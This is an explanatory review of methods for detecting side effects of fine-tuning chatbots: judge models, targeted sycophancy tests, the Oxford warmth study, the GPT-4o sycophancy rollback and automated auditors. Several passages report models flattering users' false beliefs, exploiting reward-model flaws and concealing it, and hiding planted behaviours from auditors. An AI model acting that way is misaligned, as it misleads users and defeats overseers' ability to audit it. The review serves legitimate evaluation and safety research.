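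In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned judges from open models with 8 to 24 billion weights. They tested the judges on pairs of answers to questions from DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 fields. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the researchers knew which one the judge should pick.

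### From a leaderboard to a side-effect test

A side-effect test should compare the tuned model directly with the original, rather than comparing each with a shared baseline as leaderboards do. A strong outside baseline wins most comparisons against either model, and a prompt on which both lose reveals little about which is better. In Dubois and colleagues' results, the small Alpaca-7B model had a win rate of 2.6 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, so a moderate loss of quality would have been very hard to detect. Against its own earlier version, an unchanged model would have an expected win rate of 50 percent.

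The original and fine-tuned models must answer the same prompts, and the choice of prompts matters more than it does for a leaderboard. Arena-Hard's selection process favours technical problems and gave low scores to requests such as one for tips on flirting by text message. But if a company has made its chatbot friendlier, side effects may be most likely in casual or personal conversations, so the company should add such prompts.

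The judge should not know which model wrote which answer. Neutral labels such as "Assistant A" hide the models' identities but can themselves influence the judge. When Zheng and colleagues exchanged the names of the two assistants in the instructions, an early Claude model gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 56.2 percent of cases, up from 23.8 percent. The tester should therefore give each model each label equally often and remove any statement in which a chatbot names itself, although these steps cannot hide a friendlier tone.

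Helpfulness also needs its own score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests largely neglect safety and combine accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single number. The alignment score in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* covers human values, helpfulness and safety together. That is a reasonable way to find answers that are bad overall, but if the score falls, the tester can't tell whether the chatbot has become more dangerous or only less useful.

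Refusals can cause similar confusion. Suppose the judge gives every refusal a 1 and both models average 7.5 on the prompts they answer. If the original model refuses 2 percent of prompts and the tuned model refuses 6 percent, the overall average falls from 7.37 to 7.11, even though the answers are no worse. The tester should report the refusal rate, then compare helpfulness on the prompts that both models answered. Testing harmlessness requires a separate set of risky requests, because a judge that grades only helpfulness may give the best marks to the chatbot that complies with them.

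### Keeping the judge fixed

A company may score its original chatbot in January and the tuned one in March. If the provider of the judge model has upgraded it in between, the scores may differ even if the chatbots do not. Suppose the new judge is stricter and marks everything half a point lower:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Tuned model | 7.6 | 7.1 |

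Both judges score the tuned model 0.2 higher than the original. But if the company compares the original's January score, 7.4, with the tuned model's March score, 7.1, it will conclude that fine-tuning lowered the chatbot's helpfulness by 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge changes. In a pairwise comparison, one judge sees both answers at once, so greater strictness affects both equally. A new judge may still give more weight to brevity or warmth, which would change the win rate. If the company compares each model with an outside baseline, but does so at different times, it has the same problem as with absolute scores.

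Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge can matter considerably. They ran Arena-Hard with four judge models and compared each judge's ranking of 20 chatbots with the ranking from people's votes in Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama-3-70B. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than these four judges, which come from different companies, but a tester can't assume that they are.

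The tester should use a dated version of the judge rather than a name that always points to the latest one, and keep its instructions, temperature and reference answers the same. *JudgeBench* (2024) compared judges by changing the underlying model while keeping the instructions fixed, but a side-effect test has to keep both fixed. The tester should also save every answer so that, if the provider withdraws the judge, a new one can regrade the answers from both the original and fine-tuned models.

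An open model avoids this dependence on a provider, since anyone with a copy of its weights can run the same judge years later. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, cite the difficulty of reproducing evaluations as one reason researchers had begun to train open judges. But the four small open judges they examined did well only on test sets similar to their own training data. On MT-Bench conversations, they were 49 to 55 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4.

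A frozen judge can also become outdated. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, and every judge did worse on mathematics answers from newer, stronger models than on answers from the older ones. This is a bigger problem for a company that uses the same judge for years than for a single before-and-after test, in which the two chatbots are usually similar in ability. Such a company can change judges between tests, as long as it uses only one within each test.

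### What agreement with people establishes

The case for judge models rests largely on evidence that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the MT-Bench questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. They defined agreement as the probability that two judges, picked at random from the groups in question, give the same verdict on a random question. The results for the first turn were:

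| | Ties included (33% by chance) | Ties excluded (50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (absolute scores) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80 percent of the time comes from the right-hand column. That column leaves out every comparison that GPT-4 or the person called a tie, or in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. For pairwise comparison, this removed 36 percent of the votes. The left-hand column is more relevant to a side-effect test, which will probably produce many ties because the two chatbots are so similar.

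The table also does not show that GPT-4 judges better than a person. A judge that tends to side with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Still, the result supports using GPT-4 as a substitute for one human rater on questions like these.

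The raters supplied preferences, and people can prefer an answer that is wrong or flattering. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", partly because its users may pay more attention to surface features than to facts. A judge model that matched users' preferences perfectly might also have scored the sycophantic GPT-4o update highly.

The greatest weakness of this evidence for detecting side effects is that the models ranged widely, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. When Zheng and colleagues looked at each pair of models separately, leaving out ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people was close to 100 percent for the most unequal pairs but only about 70 percent for the closest ones. GPT-4 was also less consistent on close pairs. When the order of the answers was swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 98.8 percent of comparisons between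 GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 65 percent when both answers came from GPT-3.5. Comparing a chatbot with its fine-tuned version is usually much closer to the second case.

A benchmark's ranking can correlate highly with a human ranking even if the benchmark often fails to separate similar models. MT-Bench's ranking of 20 leading chatbots had a correlation of 0.90 with people's votes, but Li and colleagues found that it could confidently separate the two models in only 22.6 percent of the 190 possible pairs, compared with 87.4 percent for Arena-Hard. They mention successive versions from one training run as a case where a test needs this ability.

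Before relying on a judge model, a tester can check how often it agrees with people who compare a few hundred pairs of answers from the original and tuned models without knowing which model produced each answer. This costs far less than having people rate everything, and it measures agreement on the kind of difference the test has to detect.

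## The case for targeted tests of behaviour

In a targeted test for sycophancy, the tester writes messages in which a user states a false belief, and counts how often each model agrees.

General tests can miss a rise in sycophancy because few of their prompts can elicit it. Suppose that 2 percent of the prompts in a general test contain a user's mistaken belief, and that fine-tuning raises the rate at which the chatbot endorses those beliefs from 20 to 60 percent. If nothing else changes, the share of bad answers rises by 0.8 percentage points on the general test, but by 40 points on a test where every prompt contains a mistaken belief.

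Tests based on preferences may favour the more sycophantic chatbot. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings.

### The warmth experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who tuned five models to sound warmer. They published it in *Nature* in April 2026, following an earlier preprint version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

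The training data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted these by type of request and drew equally from each type, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that the training would not teach the models to stop refusing. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in the voice of a close, supportive friend without changing the facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

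They used LoRA to fine-tune four open models and OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to compare a reply's probability after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models as they were after two passes.

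The tests used four sets of questions with known answers. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o marked each reply against the answer key. On average, the warm models made more errors on every set:

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
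| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |

The preprint gives 5.2 points for Disinfo and the same figures for the rest. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* includes an example. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version replied that many people believe he did escape, and that declassified American documents support the idea.

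Ibrahim and colleagues combined the results in a logistic regression, which estimates how warmth tuning changes the odds of a wrong answer while allowing for differences between models and question sets. The coefficient was 0.4266, so the tuning multiplied the odds by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. A model that got 20 percent of questions wrong before tuning would get nearly 28 percent wrong afterwards, as its odds of a wrong answer rose from 0.25 to about 0.38. Across all the models and question sets, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

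This is well below the widely reported rise of 10 to 30 points, which appears in both Ibrahim and colleagues' abstract and the university's announcement. None of the four averages in the table reaches 10 points. Rises that large occurred only with some models and some kinds of prompt.

### Sadness and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked each question with an added remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot, or how much was at stake. One sad remark was "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Each question had nine versions, including the unmodified one, and they asked each version with and without a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

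Emotional remarks from users widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.43 to 8.87 points, and expressions of sadness widened it to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users expressed admiration for the chatbot, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. In the preprint, the researchers compared the gap for sadness with an unadjusted average of 6.8 points and described it as nearly doubling. In *Nature*, they compared it with the regression estimate of 7.43 points and called it a 60 percent increase.

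When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Sycophancy does not explain the whole gap, because the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief. In the preprint, that gap was 7.6 points, so the false belief added about 3.4. When users stated a false belief and made an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points.

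The preprint also has results for each model. The table shows the rise in error rate, averaged over the question sets, next to the change in the MMLU score, all in percentage points:

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With false belief | With both | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | −8.6 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 | +1.2 |
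| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 | −2.1 |

Qwen-32B is the clearest case of behaviour getting worse while a general score stayed about level. Its MMLU score rose slightly, but its error rate rose by 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief. Results on the other general tests changed little for any model, by at most 2.7 points on GSM8K and at most 1.9 points in refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

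The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that small models may lose capability more easily during fine-tuning. They treat Llama-8B as the only exception, but GPT-4o's fall of 2.1 points was also larger than the uncertainty in its scores. Llama-8B's results are also a reason not to rely on targeted tests alone, because it did almost as well as before on the unmodified questions in the four sets.

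The effect of sadness varied between models. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small had smaller rises in errors with sad remarks than without them, so the overall increase came from the other three models.

TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA are public benchmarks with answer keys, so a developer who ran them in free text would have noticed most of these losses without suspecting anything about warmth. The results with remarks added to the questions are a stronger argument for targeted tests. Llama-8B's error rate rose by 0.2 points on the plain questions but by 15.1 points when a sad user stated a false belief, and standard benchmarks rarely contain such messages.

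### Ruling out other explanations

The warm models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench were stable, so the models had probably not become less capable in general or stopped refusing harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues made three further checks.

Shorter replies probably explain only a small part of the warm models' extra errors. The warm models wrote 143 fewer characters on average, and the judge had instructions to accept a reply if any part of it matched the answer key, so longer replies had more chances to be marked correct. The researchers added length to the regression, which in effect compares warm and original replies of equal length. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. The estimated effect of warmth tuning fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

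Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have raised error rates. As a matched control, they tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style that was concise, direct and emotionally neutral. (The preprint reports only two cold models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B.) The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79 percent of conditions, compared with around 90 percent in the preprint.

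This control has two weaknesses. First, the researchers had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one (a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25) because the cold training was unstable. A lower rate changes a model less, whatever the data. Second, the cold style raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points in the preprint, so it may have hidden some damage caused by the conversations themselves. A control trained on the same conversations with no rewriting would avoid this.

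*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation on these grounds. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the loss after tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations to distribution shift, a mismatch between those conversations and the model's earlier training data, rather than to the warm rewriting. If that applies to Ibrahim and colleagues' models, warmth caused only part of the 7.43 points. That would still leave unexplained why the cold models, trained on the same conversations, lost so little. The paper also does not rule out harm from warmth training, because reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy also weakened factual recall in its experiments.

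As a last check, Ibrahim and colleagues made the original models warmer without training, by putting the warmth instructions in the system prompt. This rules out damage from changing the weights. Accuracy fell again, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. In the preprint's averages, Qwen-32B lost between 1.6 and 11.8 points depending on the kind of prompt, while Llama-70B's results ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 3.7. The support from this check therefore comes largely from Qwen-32B, one of the two models.

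Refusals may have inflated Llama-70B's measured loss on MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates except on Disinfo. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version only 50. If the warm model answered all the additional prompts incorrectly, its error rate would rise by up to 4 points. This can't explain the losses of Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small, which refused slightly more medical questions after tuning.

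### A similar result for privacy

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different behaviour in *Privacy Collapse*. They tested whether a chatbot with access to a user's emails, files or earlier conversations can identify when it is inappropriate to share that information. Their main test, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios, each with a correct choice.

Researchers tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 3,000 examples from a collection of empathetic conversations. The models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by a relative 24.3 and 20.4 percent. Tuning on customer-support conversations lowered it by 17.1 and 18.9 percent, while tuning on school math problems had almost no effect. The models tuned on conversations did as well as before or better on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and their results on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks, changed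 by at most 2 percent. A company that ran only those two tests would have concluded that the tuning was harmless.

Goel and colleagues also built a matched control. They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant looked through the user's information without asking, and in the other it asked permission first. Models trained on the first kind lost an average of 70.2 percent of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, while those trained on the second lost less than 1.5 percent. The loss therefore came from the habit of using information freely, which was appropriate in the training examples but which the models carried over to situations where it was not. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds, so an unlucky run is an unlikely explanation.

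### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how a side effect can go undetected in a large testing process that has no test for it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, describes the testing in more detail.

OpenAI's update had looked good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. In the A/B tests, OpenAI compared the models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures show whether users like a model, but not whether it flatters them. The expert testers' list of things to check did not include sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

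The safety evaluations were unlikely to help, because those that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track long-term progress. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet produced a test that a new model had to pass.

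OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

It then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some users try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

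These accounts are good evidence that a sycophancy test was missing. They do not show that such a test would have stopped the release, because OpenAI does not report how the withdrawn model scored on one. The only warning before release came from experts who were not testing a particular hypothesis, and the company overruled them.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says its own measurements show that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o.

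### Goblins

A later case was less serious, but OpenAI traced its cause more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. No evaluation score fell. The company investigated only after users complained that the model had become overfamiliar and a researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in a check of its verbal habits.

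The habit was most common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers that contained them.

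OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. But as the mentions increased during training in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. Later models also learned from earlier models' answers, which reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too.

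A program that counts words could have measured this side effect with almost no effort. But nobody would have thought to count the word "goblin" beforehand, so the case also shows the most obvious limit of targeted tests, which is that they only detect changes someone has thought to look for.

### Finding only what one looks for

A targeted test can detect only changes that somebody has thought of. Some changes are very hard to anticipate, such as emergent misalignment, in which tuning on insecure code or other narrow data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Reading the training data helps only a little in anticipating changes, since the researchers Ye and colleagues tested did little better than guessing.

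Defenders of targeted tests can reply that many side effects recur. Sycophancy was a known risk before the GPT-4o update, and a company that has had a problem once can test every later model for it. The purpose of the training also suggests what to look for. A chatbot trained to be warmer may contradict people less often, and one trained to be more proactive may use information without permission. Methods that compare two models without looking for a particular side effect can identify more behaviours to test for.

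Even for a known risk such as sycophancy, one test may not be enough. The *Verbal tics* review mentions a study by Kim and colleagues, who measured how well ten models resisted increasing pressure from a user in medical conversations. The models ranked differently than in SycEval, another sycophancy test. A chatbot may resist pressure on medical facts but flatter a user's business plan, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence that it would pass the other.

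### Prompts unlike real use

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk, because messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotional remark and a factual question may be rare in practice. They also say the risk could be greater than they measured, because they trained on ordinary conversations and a company building a companion chatbot might use much more intimate ones, which could have a stronger effect.

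A targeted test measures how often a model goes wrong on a certain kind of message. To estimate the harm in use, the tester also needs to know how common such messages are. Digital Trends reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each sent one message a week, and 1 in 10,000 of those messages combined an emotional remark with a false belief, that would be 90,000 messages. A rise of 12.1 percentage points in the error rate would then mean about 10,900 more wrong answers a week. A developer can replace the assumed 1 in 10,000 with the rate found in a sample of real conversations, and use messages from that sample as test prompts.

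### Chance findings from many tests

A developer who takes this advice will run many tests, and some will show a change by chance. If fine-tuning has no effect and the developer runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues used 18 versions of each question in four question sets, which gives 72 comparisons for each pair of models. About four of these would be significant by chance.

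The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) is at most 0.005. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real changes.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that the tester reports as real. The tester puts the m p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

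p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

All the results up to that rank count as significant. Here are the six smallest p-values from an imaginary set of ten tests, with the other four all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

Rank 4 is the highest rank that meets its threshold, so the tester reports four changes. The tester would report six without a correction and only two with Bonferroni.

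Before a release, missing a real side effect may be worse than investigating a false one. A developer can therefore start with a lenient threshold for flagging changes, then use new prompts to repeat every test that shows one. A chance result will usually disappear when the test is repeated. New prompts cannot rule out random variation in a single training run, so a developer who wants to attribute the change to the data also needs training runs with other seeds.

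## The case for comparing models without a fixed test

Nobody had a reason to test for goblins until users complained. Open-ended comparison avoids this problem because the tester looks for any difference between the two models' answers, or between the numbers inside the models, before building a test.

The best argument for comparing models without a fixed test is an experiment in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. The researchers changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly, which is not fine-tuning but raises the same question about side effects. One edit changed the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler was living when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. On 135 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and values, the model's probability of agreeing changed by only about 1.5 percentage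 points on average. But when it wrote freely, the edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union, and it turned ordinary prompts into psychological questionnaires. A developer would be unlikely to prepare a test for either change.

### Proposing differences from paired answers

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of prompts with answers from two models and propose ways the answers differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two cheaper judge models then rated other pairs of answers on each proposed difference. The researchers dropped a difference if the judges disagreed too much or if it barely separated the models. GPT-4o then proposed more differences after studying the answers that the remaining ones had assigned to the wrong model. After three rounds, the list distinguished Llama-3-70B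 from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for a list GPT-4o had written in advance.

Dunlap and colleagues also ran the method on answers by people and by ChatGPT, whose differences 200 annotators had already described. It found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts, which is a serious gap in a search for side effects. A language model can recognise a friendlier tone from the text alone, but it needs the correct facts to recognise a false statement.

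The 2026 method that found the Albanian politicians has a stricter check. It sorts prompts into groups by topic and gets answers from both models. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in about 100 words. A second model then sees this description and one answer to a new prompt, without knowing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The researchers summarise the ratings as an AUC:

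AUC = P(rating of a random original answer > rating of a random tuned answer)

Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the description doesn't help tell the models apart, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly. The method keeps descriptions whose AUC is significantly above 0.5 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

To test it, the researchers planted known changes. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like someone with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They used only prompts about the other 35 traits. For every trait, each of the four runs produced at least one description that matched it, according to a judge model.

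That criterion is lenient. If the judge wrongly saw a match in one description out of ten, it would find at least one false match among 35 descriptions more than 97 percent of the time. The share of prompt groups that revealed the trait is more informative. It averaged 65 percent, ranging from 88 percent for a desire to influence the world to 10 percent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when told to. These rates may be higher than a tester would get with a subtle effect of fine-tuning, because an instruction to play a character affects most answers.

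The evidence on false alarms is encouraging but indirect. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with a version fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions of differences from prompts about personality passed the check. On prompts that asked the models to finish a sentence from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. According to those descriptions, the tuned model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. Comparing the original model with itself would measure false alarms more directly, because every difference that passed would be a false alarm.

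Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used models with changes planted by fine-tuning. They collected the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and tried two methods of comparing them. In the first, a language model described the differences between paired answers, and software grouped similar descriptions. In the second, a separate model read the answers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder broke that model's internal activity into interpretable features. The researchers could then see which features were more common with one model's answers than with the other's.

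Both methods worked on a Qwen model tuned on risky financial advice. On 500 new prompts, the judge flagged harmful advice in only 3.4 percent of cases, but always from the tuned model. The first method also showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed to detect the trained assumption in a Gemma model tuned to assume that the user is a woman, though they did report real side effects: shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption on these prompts, and a method based only on answers can't detect a change that the prompts don't bring out.

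### Turning a proposed difference into a rate

A description that passes such a check may still be partly wrong, because it often combines several claims and one true claim can be enough to tell the models apart. The tester should therefore split the description into single claims and measure each on new prompts.

Suppose the search proposes that "the tuned model asks fewer clarifying questions". The tester first defines a clarifying question as one whose answer the chatbot needs in order to do the task, which excludes offers such as "Shall I make it shorter?" The tester then collects 400 new prompts, has people mark which are ambiguous, and gets an answer to each from both models. Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer count the questions:

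| Prompts | Number | Original model asks | Tuned model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Clear | 300 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 400 | 72 (18%) | 40 (10%) |

If the original model asked a question and the tuned model didn't on 44 prompts, and the reverse happened on 12, the McNemar test gives z = (44 − 12) / √56 ≈ 4.3, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting both the frequency of each difference (the share of prompts on which it appears) and its accuracy (the share of those prompts on which it points to the right model). Here the frequency is 56/400, or 14 percent, and the accuracy is 44/56, or 79 percent. The net difference of 8 percentage points would be the same if the models differed on only 8 percent of prompts but always in the same direction.

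The table also shows why the choice of prompts matters. The tuned model asks fewer clarifying questions on clear requests, which most users would welcome. But it also asks them on 36 percent of ambiguous requests, down from 60 percent, so it probably answers the wrong question more often.

Some differences can be checked without a judge. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both methods indicated that the newer one used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A text search confirmed this, showing that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

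### Automated auditors

The methods above send each model a fixed set of prompts. An automated auditor instead holds a conversation and adapts to the model's replies. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tester writes a short instruction, such as to play a patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them. An auditor model plays the user, invents any files or tools the scenario needs, and can return to an earlier point to try another message. A judge model then quotes relevant parts of the transcript and scores it on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.

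Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models, using five models as auditors and judges in every combination, which produced 2,775 sets of scores per model. To test the effect of fine-tuning, the tester would run the same instructions on the original and tuned models. Petri's scores suit this use because Anthropic considers them informative for comparing models but rarely meaningful in absolute terms.

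Because the auditor adapts to each reply, the original and tuned models soon face different conversations, and a difference in score may come from the auditor rather than the fine-tuning. To check for this, the tester can run each instruction many times and audit the original model twice. Another difficulty is that Petri mostly explores situations that a person has already thought of. Anthropic found that auditors were not very good at inventing scenarios and did best with specific instructions.

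A second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), can check what an auditor finds. It takes a named behaviour, generates scenarios for it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Anthropic tested Bloom by using system prompts to give Claude models ten different quirks. Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a known change, but the testers had told it which behaviour to look for.

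Auditors do worse when researchers train a model to hide the change. Anthropic trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots and to conceal that it was doing so, and automated probing did not uncover this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as sycophancy, which the models do not disclose when asked. Their automated investigator had less success with models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour than with those trained on synthetic documents. Ordinary side effects should be easier to find, since nobody trains a model to hide them, but ordinary supervised tuning also uses demonstrations, the harder case in *AuditBench*.

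### Comparing activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the original and tuned models read the same text, the tester can subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers averaged the difference at the middle layer:

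δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Here h is the list of activations. The researchers then interpreted δ in two ways. First, they translated it into the words most closely associated with it. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answered a question, which exaggerated what the model had learned in fine-tuning. When they did this to a model tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

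They tested the method on 33 models with planted changes, including false facts, harmful advice and a fondness for cats. GPT-5 received the activation results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to work out what the tuning was for. It identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

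*Persona vectors* use activations to look for particular traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can create one from a verbal description of a trait, by subtracting the average activations in answers without the trait from the average in answers with it. If v is the resulting vector, the tester can calculate how far fine-tuning has moved the model in that direction:

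shift = (average h_tuned − average h_original) · v / |v|

A positive shift suggests that the tuned model has more of the trait, so testers can screen for many traits with little effort. The textbook describes a set of ten vectors covering both ends of the Big Five personality dimensions. But someone still has to name each trait, and a shift in activations doesn't measure how often users will see a change.

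*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. If fine-tuning raises a word's probability from 1 to 4 percent, a small sample of answers might not contain the word, but the change is visible in the scores.

### Cost and access

Methods that compare models by their answers require only the ability to send prompts to both models, so outsiders can use them while the original is still available. The 2026 method cost about $18 in model fees to propose and check 200 possible differences between one pair of models, or about 9 cents each. That excludes the cost of generating tens of thousands of answers and of having people examine the findings.

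The results also depend on the checking model. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 proposals per set of prompts passed with the standard checker, compared with averages of 14 and 17 with two other checkers. Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs of VibeCheck can also produce different lists. A tester should therefore treat a list as a set of leads, and shouldn't take a short list as proof that little has changed.

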